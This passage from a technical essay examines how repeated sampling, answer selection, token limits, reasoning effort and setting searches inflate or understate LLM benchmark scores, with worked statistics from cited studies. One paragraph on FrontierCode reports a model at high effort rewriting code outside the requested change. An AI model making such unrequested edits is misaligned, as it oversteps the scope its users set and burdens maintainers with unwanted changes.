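5. Tune separately at each budget and allow enough trials at both. Report the cost of the search apart from the cost of answering. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define the quantity of interest as the average score on new questions when someone runs the whole tuning procedure and uses its result. Estimating that average directly means repeating the search, ideally with different tuning questions, since one search may be lucky or unlucky.
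6. Run all four combinations on the same held-out questions, several times each, and record the tokens they actually use. If the costs differ within a budget, measure the default at several costs and compare at the matching point, as Mirzaei did.
7. Calculate the tuning gain at each budget, the compute gain under each group of settings, and the interaction. For the interaction's standard error, apply the formula to each question separately, then divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. If that standard deviation were 0.7, the standard error would be 5.8 points with 144 questions and 2.2 points with 1,000.
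8. Publish all four scores with their uncertainty. If the interaction is small compared with the gains, the averages over the two orders are a reasonable summary. If it is large, give the tuning gain at each budget instead. The gain at the small budget estimates how far a single-attempt leaderboard score falls short at the same cost, while the gain at the large budget matters to someone who will pay for more compute anyway.

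## Repeated attempts and the choice of the best answer

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to sample more answers to each question. This raises the chance that at least one is correct, but the user still has to find it.

Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's questions 90% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 46%. In 32 independent attempts, it almost certainly solves each easy question at least once and has a 48% chance (1 − 0.98³²) of solving each hard one. Pass@32 is therefore about 74%.

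A majority vote over the same 32 answers does much worse. The correct answer nearly always wins on the easy half, which adds 5 points to the overall score. If a wrong answer is the most common one on the hard half, the vote loses the occasional success that a single attempt would have there, which lowers the score by 1 point. The vote then scores about 50%, a gain of 4 points compared with 28 for pass@32. With 100 attempts, pass@k would reach 93%, while the vote would stay at 50%.

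Whether a user can get 74% or only 50% depends on the task. Someone with a reliable check, such as a program that verifies a proof, can run the model until an attempt passes or it has made 32 attempts. That takes about 12 attempts per question on average, since the easy questions rarely need more than one. Someone without a check has to vote or find another way to choose. In both cases the improvement comes from extra compute, because the prompt and the temperature haven't changed.

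### Coverage rises while voting levels off

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed how wide the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it can become. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on four sets of maths and programming problems, and measured "coverage", the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On 128 MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without knowing which were correct: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the success rate of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

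All three methods levelled off at around 100 answers. Voting did so because, as in the worked example, a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts raises coverage but never wins a vote.

To estimate pass@k, Brown and colleagues drew N answers to a problem, counted the C correct ones and calculated the chance that a random group of k contains at least one:

pass@k = 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

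They then averaged the scores over problems. If 2 of 100 answers to a problem are correct, pass@10 for that problem is 19%. The formula uses all N answers, so it is less noisy than drawing ten answers once and checking whether any is correct.

An average pass@1 cannot replace this calculation, because difficulty varies between problems. Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the same MATH answers in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. The measured success rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

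High coverage may partly reflect lucky guesses, since many MATH answers are short numbers. Coverage on MATH for the tiny Pythia-160M model rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. For the larger Llama model, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers and found it valid in more than 90% of cases. They did not report a similar check for Pythia.

The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs that each change one file. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. A user with a new bug could not normally reproduce the 56%, because the tests used to identify successful attempts include some written for the human fix, which don't exist yet for a new bug. The tests also gave inconsistent results on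 11.3% of the tasks, so more attempts gave wrong repairs more chances to pass by luck, but the results were similar without those tasks.

Repeated sampling can still be good value when answers can be checked. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold solved 26.7% for $51. Comparing the models at one attempt each understates what the cheaper model can do for the same money.

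### Checks that make mistakes

Most checks accept some wrong answers. Iyengar derives the effect for a user who submits a random answer from those the check accepts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the check accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The check then accepts an attempt with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is

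(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N and sets a ceiling on the product. The second is the chance that the check accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows.

Suppose the check in the worked example accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On the hard questions, only 29% of accepted answers are then correct. The overall score with 32 attempts falls from 74% to 63%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 64%.

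In practice, tests can accept far more than 5% of wrong programs. Iyengar compared the original HumanEval tests with a stricter set across 17 models. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A test suite that works well for selecting a weak model's answers can therefore work poorly for a strong model.

Checks also reject correct answers, which matters most when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar examined an agent whose repairs a second model had rated. With one attempt per task, submitting only the repairs rated more likely right than wrong lowered the score from 32.5% to 25.1%; a filter like this can raise the score only when there are several attempts per task.

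Even the tests that define a benchmark's correct answers can be too lenient. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not merge many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Picking the attempt that passes those tests therefore raises the score more than it raises the amount of usable work.

### Choosing without an answer key

Some later selection methods beat voting, but the best ones usually depend on a stronger model. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four answers per question from small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. When the answers disagreed, either the same small model or gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open model, judged them. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The scores are percentages.

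| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 85.1 | 51.6 | 20.5 |
| Majority vote of four | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Small model checks its own answers | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b chooses | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Oracle selection | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

The small models did worse when they checked their own answers than when they voted. They used a structured form for the self-check, while gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely in the row shown. The form doesn't explain the difference, because gpt-oss-120b still beat the vote by 3.5 to 5.9 points when it used the same form.

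The vote is already good evidence, so a judge has to be very reliable to justify overruling it. On the GSM8K development questions, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 78% of the time, while an answer with one vote was correct 10% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that choosing the single-vote answer makes sense only if the judge is at least 32 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. That ratio was 1.6 for the small models judging their own answers and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

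Half of the questions were altered versions of benchmark problems, and the researchers accepted only those that gpt-oss-120b solved. This could have inflated the model's results, but it still beat the vote by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points on the unaltered half.

Agrawal and colleagues did not have gpt-oss-120b answer the questions alone, so their experiment cannot show whether it was selecting well or solving the questions itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) makes that comparison for questions about long videos. On TempCompass, one of its five benchmarks, a stronger model called Muse Spark 1.1 chose among eight answers from Qwen3.5-27B. Muse's choices scored 87.2%, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. But Muse scored about a point higher when it answered the questions without seeing Qwen's answers. The 8-point gain is therefore almost no evidence about Qwen's ability, since a user could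 have got it by running Muse alone.

On Video-Holmes, a harder set with six options per question, a single answer from Qwen scored 55.6%, a vote over eight answers scored 58.9%, and oracle selection scored 78.8%. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0%, but its lead over the vote was no longer significant under stricter scoring. When Qwen judged its own eight answers, it did no better than the vote.

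The oracle figure is also less impressive than it looks, because eight random guesses at a six-option question would include the correct option 77% of the time.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used public data in which eight models judged answers to MATH-500 and GPQA questions. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment changed the MATH-500 score by at most 0.3 points in either direction. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority vote added 1.2 points when the judges chose among 4 answers and 4.8 points when they chose among 64.

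A method for choosing the best answer can work on one task and fail on another. On MATH-500, using a score that combined many judges and reward models led to a correct choice 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges alone. On GPQA, the same method was correct 43% of the time, which was less often than a single judgment.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a trained selector. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the selector had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting, on puzzles with both right and wrong answers to choose from. It added little on GSM8K. Anyone can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, so the large gain came on a task that didn't need a trained selector.

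For a single model on a task with no way to check answers, the gain from voting is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much repeated attempts can raise the score. In the two experiments with small models and video questions, voting added 3 to 5 points using four to eight times the compute.

### The Capability Frontier

*The Capability Frontier* gives a much larger estimate. Fowler and colleagues ran 21 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times each on 16 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, medicine, factual knowledge, following instructions and agent tasks. They start from the best single model on each benchmark, then give an oracle more and more freedom to choose.

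| What the oracle chooses | Average accuracy | Average cut in errors | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best single model) | 82.4% | – | $0.17 |
| One model for each question | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
| The best of 21 answers, one per model | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| The best of 210 answers, ten per model | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

The oracle needs every model's true success rate on a question to choose one model for it, and ten runs give only a rough estimate. Taking the highest of 21 rough estimates favours lucky models. For example, if all 21 models had a 50% chance on a question, the best observed rate over ten runs would average 79%, though no choice of model could do better than 50%.

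Fowler and colleagues correct for this in two ways. The first recalculates the oracle's score with fewer runs per model, fits a curve to how the score falls as runs are added, and extends the curve to an unlimited number of runs. The second estimates each question's difficulty and each model's aptitude for different topics, then calculates success rates from these estimates. Without the correction, accuracy would have been too high by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%. These percentages appear to be relative, since the largest difference in the paper's results is 4.5 percentage points, on BigCodeBench (53.6% before correction and 49.1% after).

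The simple decay formula fits well only from about 50 runs. The researchers had ten, so they used a more flexible curve and tested it on artificial data. The remaining error is probably small compared with the 6.4-point gain from choosing a model for each question. Choosing among finished answers doesn't need the same correction, because a judge can submit a correct answer even if the model reached it by luck.

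The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is misleading. The 82% is the average reduction in error rate across benchmarks, so a rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on a Python test counts as a 100% reduction. Average accuracy rose by 12.8 points, a 73% reduction in the average error rate.

That result also assumes a judge that never errs and costs nothing. The paper describes the comparison as cost-matched, but by its own figures, the method costs about 55 times as much as the best single model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 74.2% while the cost per task rose from $2.61 to $123. Fowler and colleagues expect that stopping at the first correct answer would make the method much cheaper, but that would require the same perfect judge.

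The oracle reached 100% on GPQA-Diamond with one answer from each of the 21 models. Twenty-one random guesses at a four-option question would include the correct answer 99.8% of the time, so the score is no evidence of hidden scientific knowledge.

The 54% result is more relevant to real use because it doesn't require a judge for finished answers and costs less than the best single model. But it requires knowing in advance which model is most likely to solve each question, which a real system has to predict from the question alone.

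Both figures pool 21 models, so neither measures how far a single model's score falls short. Every model ran with its provider's default settings, without per-task tuning, and Fowler and colleagues leave the effect of prompts and sampling settings to future work. On average, a model's success rate on a question over its ten runs was within about 8 points of either 0% or 100%, so a few more attempts would change the result on only a limited number of questions.

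All eleven researchers list Martian as an affiliation, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its documentation describes its product as a router that sends each request to the best model for it. A second product, *Gateway*, gives customers access to more than 200 models. Evidence that a mixture of models beats any single one helps to sell both. This doesn't invalidate the measurements, but it is a reason to look closely at the headline claim.

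### Tasks that report their own score

Some tasks come close to having a perfect, free judge. Joel Becker (2026) argues this about RE-Bench in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems from METR, where he works. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* measures agents on RE-Bench by score@k, the best score from k runs. Score@k is the counterpart of pass@k for tasks with a range of scores.

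Becker and his colleagues found that the score kept rising as they collected more data. They had expected the curve to flatten quickly as they added runs, because the agents of the time, built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seemed far too weak for the problems. In the early data, the curve appeared to level off slightly between 12 and 20 runs.

A user could obtain this gain without an answer key, because RE-Bench agents can usually see their score while they work. A simple scaffold could run several independent attempts and submit the one with the highest score. A published score from one attempt therefore understates what the same model can do at a higher cost. Becker notes that the score from a single attempt usually levels off as it runs longer, so starting again can be a better use of the extra time.

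A reader replied that picking the best of k attempts should give at most logarithmic returns. If returns are logarithmic, going from 10 attempts to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40, and each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional attempts as the last.

Becker extends the argument to benchmarks where the evidence is weaker. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would probably take a person several hours. He expects recent models to do much better with a budget comparable to the cost of that person's time, but gives no measurements at that budget. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce research papers and grades the work against a rubric they can't see. An agent that made ten attempts would have to judge which was best, so extra attempts would raise the same selection problem as on maths questions without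 an answer key.

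## Longer reasoning and larger token budgets

An evaluator can also use extra compute within a single run by raising the reasoning effort, the token limit or the number of answers the model may submit before the run ends. In the broadest study of this kind, moving from a typical published token limit to a much larger one raised average scores by about 12 points on two benchmarks and by 0.3 to 1.3 points on three others. These gains come almost entirely from the extra compute, so they matter to someone willing to pay for longer runs.

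### How a token cap turns unfinished work into failure

An unfinished answer usually earns no credit, so a run that hits its token limit with most of a program written counts as a failure, just like a run that had made little progress. The table gives an invented example of how many tokens two models need to solve each of five tasks.

| Task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
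| B | 0.6 million | 0.5 million |
| C | 3 million | 2 million |
| D | Never solves it | 6 million |
| E | Never solves it | 15 million |

With a cap of 1 million tokens, both models score 40%. With 10 million, the older model scores 60% and the newer one 80%. With 20 million, the older model still scores 60% and the newer one scores 100%. The smallest cap therefore understates the older model's score by 20 points and the newer one's by 60, and makes the two look equally good.

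A token cap tends to cut off the tasks that take people longest first. *More compute, more capability*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take. It covers 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security exercises. The minimum token count rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot.

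High reasoning effort can also use up the token limit. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, with a limit of 256,000 output tokens. When an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic sampled it again at a lower effort, which was necessary for one of the 24 solutions. A panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Without the second try, Anthropic would have recorded a failure on a problem the model could solve.

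### Six models with more room

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much typical limits matter in practice. They tested three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro contain software tasks.
- FrontierMath contains very hard maths problems with answers that a program can check.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions from many fields.
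- HealthBench contains medical conversations, and a second model grades the responses against doctors' criteria.

Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs it learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. A run ended when the model reached the token cap, submitted equivalent answers three times in a row or, in the runs with feedback, gave a fully correct answer.

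The researchers took typical limits from published evaluations and converted limits on time or turns into tokens. The scores below are averages over the six models and both kinds of run. Each score at the typical limit is the score at the cap minus the reported gain.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Score at typical limit | Score at cap | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
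| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 29.8% | 41.7% | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 50.8% | 62.5% | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 64.4% | 65.7% | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 67.0% | 67.3% | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | – | – | 0.3 |

HealthBench awards partial credit, so its gain is on a different scale from the other four. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the study used only 12 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than 8 percentage points.

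The small gains on software tasks depend on which limit is treated as typical. Published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns, or roughly 473,000 to 16 million tokens, and the table uses the top of that range as its baseline. TerminalBench allows up to 3.3 hours for some tasks, but its median limit is 15 minutes. According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who stops a model after 50 turns could therefore understate its performance by much more than 0.3 points.

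The HLE comparison is also rough. Published evaluations limit output tokens and accept one answer, while the study also counts input tokens and allows several answers. No such comparison is possible for many other published scores. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources of benchmark results and found that 42 did not state a token limit.

### Where the curves flatten

To decide whether a model was still improving at the cap, the researchers calculated

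growth at cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The gain from larger token budgets was measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling. A gain below 1 point counted as a plateau.

All six models' scores levelled off within the typical limit of 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, but were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On HLE without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. There was no clear pattern on SWE-Bench Pro.

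A curve can count as "still improving" even if the gain is very small. The threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points over the last doubling. A TerminalBench curve for one model and one kind of feedback is based on 430 runs, so two late successes are enough to exceed it.

The reasons runs ended are a better guide to how much scores could still rise, because a larger cap can help only the runs that used up their tokens. Among runs with feedback, 13.2% did so on TerminalBench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on HLE and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Even if all of those runs had succeeded with more tokens, scores would have risen from 65.8% to 79.0% on TerminalBench and from 68.7% to 69.0% on SWE-Bench Pro.

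Most of the other failed runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A different prompt or scaffold might make better use of the remaining tokens, so these ceilings apply only to the study's setup. The HealthBench scores may have stayed flat because the models lack the medical knowledge, or because the scaffold or the grading held the scores down. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and HealthBench offers no such check.

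### More than one submission

Most published evaluations accept one submission per run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 and, after each one, asked the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. The table shows how many points the extra submissions added to the first submission's score, and how many submissions it took to get 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed (without / with feedback) |
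|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing resubmission adds more than 12 points, while raising the cap from 16 million to 30 million tokens adds almost nothing. The extra submissions mostly fit within the first 16 million tokens. A leaderboard that sets a generous token limit but allows only one submission can therefore understate what the model can do within that limit. On FrontierMath, the token limit matters more. The models' first submissions were right 56% of the time with a limit of 10 million tokens, but within 1 million tokens the models scored only 51%, even with several submissions.

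The feedback came from the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have. On HLE, it let a model try short answers one after another until it got one right. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions to prevent simple guessing.

The runs without feedback also relied on the answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because models that found a correct repair kept it. On that benchmark, a user could probably get most of the 12.7 points by asking the model to reconsider a few times and taking its last repair.

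### What newer models gain

McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress from older to newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for such a task.

They then estimated how each part changed with release date for a task of average difficulty. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models, with reach and reliability in percentage points. It includes earlier results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens.

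| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Capture the flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and reliability improved on five. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, both gains were larger for harder tasks, although the evidence for reliability on TerminalBench is weak.

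Efficiency improved on only four benchmarks, so the paper concludes that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. But on the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed only about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to use more tokens, and this could hide an improvement in efficiency. Among tasks that every model could solve, token use fell by 60% on the capture-the-flag tasks and 39% on TerminalBench, but there was still no clear change on HLE.

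If newer models can do tasks that need longer runs, a fixed token cap will understate their abilities more than those of older models. The evidence for this is strong only on some benchmarks. Newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, but the gain had little relation to release date on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

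The effect is largest in cybersecurity. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models complete 80% of capture-the-flag tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to 14 hours. The trend in task length across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. On The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

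### Effort levels and differences between models

The two highest levels of reasoning effort on current models are usually "xhigh" (extra high) and "max". On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, Artificial Analysis gives scores on its combined index for all five effort levels of the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 by effort level.

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in a computer terminal. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, an article in The Decoder, reports results from the testing company Vals.ai on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test.

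| Model and test | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, combined index | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, combined index | – | 43 | 47 | 50 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5, FrontierBench | 25 | – | 39 | 44.4 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5, Vibe Code Bench | 76.7 | 82 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

In each row, most of the gain comes before the highest effort levels. GPT-6 Astra gains 9 points between low and medium effort and 5 more between medium and max. Moving from xhigh to max can also be expensive. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 scored 65 at xhigh for $2.72 per task and 66 at max for $3.76. The model used 11 times as many output tokens at max as at low, where it scored 58.

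Differences between leading models are often smaller than differences between effort levels. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 53 with max effort, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's current scores span 14 points between low and max effort. The 6-point gap is only roughly comparable with this range because the index has since changed, which raised Astra's score to 57.

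FrontierBench allows a more direct comparison because Anthropic ran several models in the same scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% at its best effort level, and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.7% at max effort. Opus 5 scored higher than both when run at high effort, but would rank below both if run at low effort. Fable 5's score may be too low because safety filters sent some of its requests to an older model in 26% of its runs.

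Extra working time can also raise a score more than switching to a newer model does. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic let each model continue its work over five sessions of up to 1 million tokens each. The older Opus 4.8 passed 80% of the tests after one session and 90% after five, which was more than the 83% Opus 5 passed after one session. Opus 5 reached 93% after five.

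On other tests, no effort level closes the gap between models. AutomationBench measures whether agents can complete business tasks in simulated company software. Opus 5 scored 24% at medium effort and 26% at max, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 passed more tasks than any other model even at its lowest effort level. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% at high effort. Less than two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 99.9%. By comparison, going from high to max effort raised Opus 5's score on the older ARC-AGI-2 from 88.3% to 90.4%.

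Developers often publish scores at high effort already. In Anthropic's summary of results for Opus 5, max effort is the standard setting, so it can't be raised further. Customers who choose a lower level to save money should usually expect lower scores than the published ones.

### When more effort lowers the score

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, is a clear exception to the usual pattern. In July 2026 commentators noticed that Opus 5 scored lower on it at higher effort, and Anthropic's report confirms this. The model scored highest at medium effort, with 53.4% on the main set of tasks and 63.6% on the extended set. The report's text describes a decline above high effort, so the medium and high scores were presumably close.

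The decline comes from what the benchmark measures. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the benchmark tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a change to their code. The change must work and leave unrelated code alone, and it scores zero if it fails any essential requirement. At higher effort, Opus 5 tended to improve code it had not been asked to touch. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, another article in The Decoder, describes a task that the model solved at low effort by changing a single character. At xhigh effort, it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

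Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered performance on most of the affected tasks. This is a gain from tuning, but its size is unknown because Anthropic reported only results with the official prompt. There is a good argument for keeping that prompt. Lu and colleagues deliberately keep the task descriptions short to test whether a model can work out what a maintainer wants, and telling the model to make only the necessary changes removes part of that test.

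Other declines at higher effort settings are smaller and could be chance. Anthropic describes the difference between 44.4% and 43% on FrontierBench as within the noise, and the drop on Vibe Code Bench is also less than 2 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 states that on Vending-Bench, in which the model runs a simulated vending-machine business, it did best at high effort, not max.

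The best effort level also differs between models on the same benchmark. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* page lists GPT-6 Astra's best result as 53.3% at max effort, almost the same as Opus 5's 53.4% at medium. Cognition allows for this in its published FrontierCode scores by running each model five times at every available effort level and reporting the score from the best level, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page confirms.

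## How choosing the best setting can overstate a score

Reporting a model's score at its best effort level, as Cognition does, tends to make the score slightly too high. A measured score is the setting's true average plus or minus some luck, and an evaluator who picks the highest score is likely to pick one that luck raised. If the evaluator ran that setting again, the model would usually score lower. This selection bias can be larger than the real gain from tuning.

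### How large the bias can be

Suppose two settings both have a true score of 77%, and each measurement is equally likely to come out 3 points too high or 3 points too low. The higher of the two scores is 80% three times out of four, and 74% only when both measurements are too low. It averages 78.5%, so choosing it overstates the true score by an average of 1.5 points, even though neither setting is better.

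With L equally good settings, whose errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the true value on average by at most about

σ × √(2 ln L)

Fowler and colleagues use this expression to explain why their oracle needed a correction for lucky models. They trace the idea to a 1971 paper on auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The bias is usually smaller when some settings are truly better than others, because a clearly better setting can score highest without luck.

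GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error (σ) of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 points. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good settings and reports the best score, the average overstatement is at most σ√(2 ln 20), or 7.3 points. If the 20 errors are independent and approximately normal, the average is 1.87σ, or 5.6 points. The evaluator would then report about 82.6%, on average, for a model whose true score is 77%.

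The table gives the same calculation, in points, for other benchmark sizes and numbers of settings.

| Questions | Best of 5 settings | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 198 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

These figures are too high for most real searches because the errors are not independent. All the settings answer the same questions, so if those questions happen to be easy for the model, every setting scores well and none gains an advantage over the others. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

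For example, suppose a model always solves 60% of the questions, never solves 6% and solves the other 34% half the time. Equally good settings can score differently only on the last group. Chance on those questions gives each score a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the best of 20 settings looks 3.9 points better than it is, instead of 5.6. The bias would be larger if different prompts suited different questions, because the settings' errors would then be less correlated.

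Even 3.9 points is more than twice the largest gain any model made on LiveCodeBench when its temperature was changed from 1.0 to its best value. Someone who ran GPQA-Diamond once at each of 20 temperatures and picked the best score would probably report a gain that was mostly luck.

### Repeated runs, held-out questions and paired tests

A setting can score well through luck in which answers were sampled or which questions were on the test. Repeated runs reduce the luck in sampling. In the example above, averaging ten runs of every setting would cut the bias from 3.9 points to 1.2, but would take ten times as many runs. Another method needs fewer runs: run all 20 settings once, rerun only the winner ten times and report the average of the new runs. That average excludes any sampling luck in the winning run, although a single run per setting may not have identified the best one.

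More runs don't remove luck in the questions, because a prompt that happens to suit these 198 questions will do well on them every time, even if it is no better than the default on new ones. A held-out split, such as the one Aali and colleagues used, deals with both kinds of luck. The held-out questions play no part in choosing the setting, so the chosen setting is no more likely to be lucky on them than unlucky.

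The split also lets the evaluator estimate the bias. Suppose the winning setting scores 83% on the tuning questions and 78% on the held-out ones, while the default scores 77% and 76%. The held-out questions seem to be about 1 point harder, so roughly 4 points of the winner's tuning score were luck. This estimate is noisy, because a score on a held-out half of GPQA-Diamond, which is only 99 questions, has a standard error of about 4 points. The bias returns if the evaluator compares several settings on the held-out questions and reports the best.

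A paired test compares two settings question by question, which makes better use of a small benchmark. Suppose that, out of 198 questions, a tuned setting solves 12 that the default misses and misses 6 that the default solves. Both settings get the same result on the other 180, so those questions don't affect the lead. The tuned setting leads by 6 questions, or 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 4.2 points. Even with the smaller error, a lead this size could easily be due to chance.

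Pairing doesn't account for the number of settings someone tried. If 20 settings are all exactly as good as the default, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look different at the usual 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.25%.

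### The dispute over min-p

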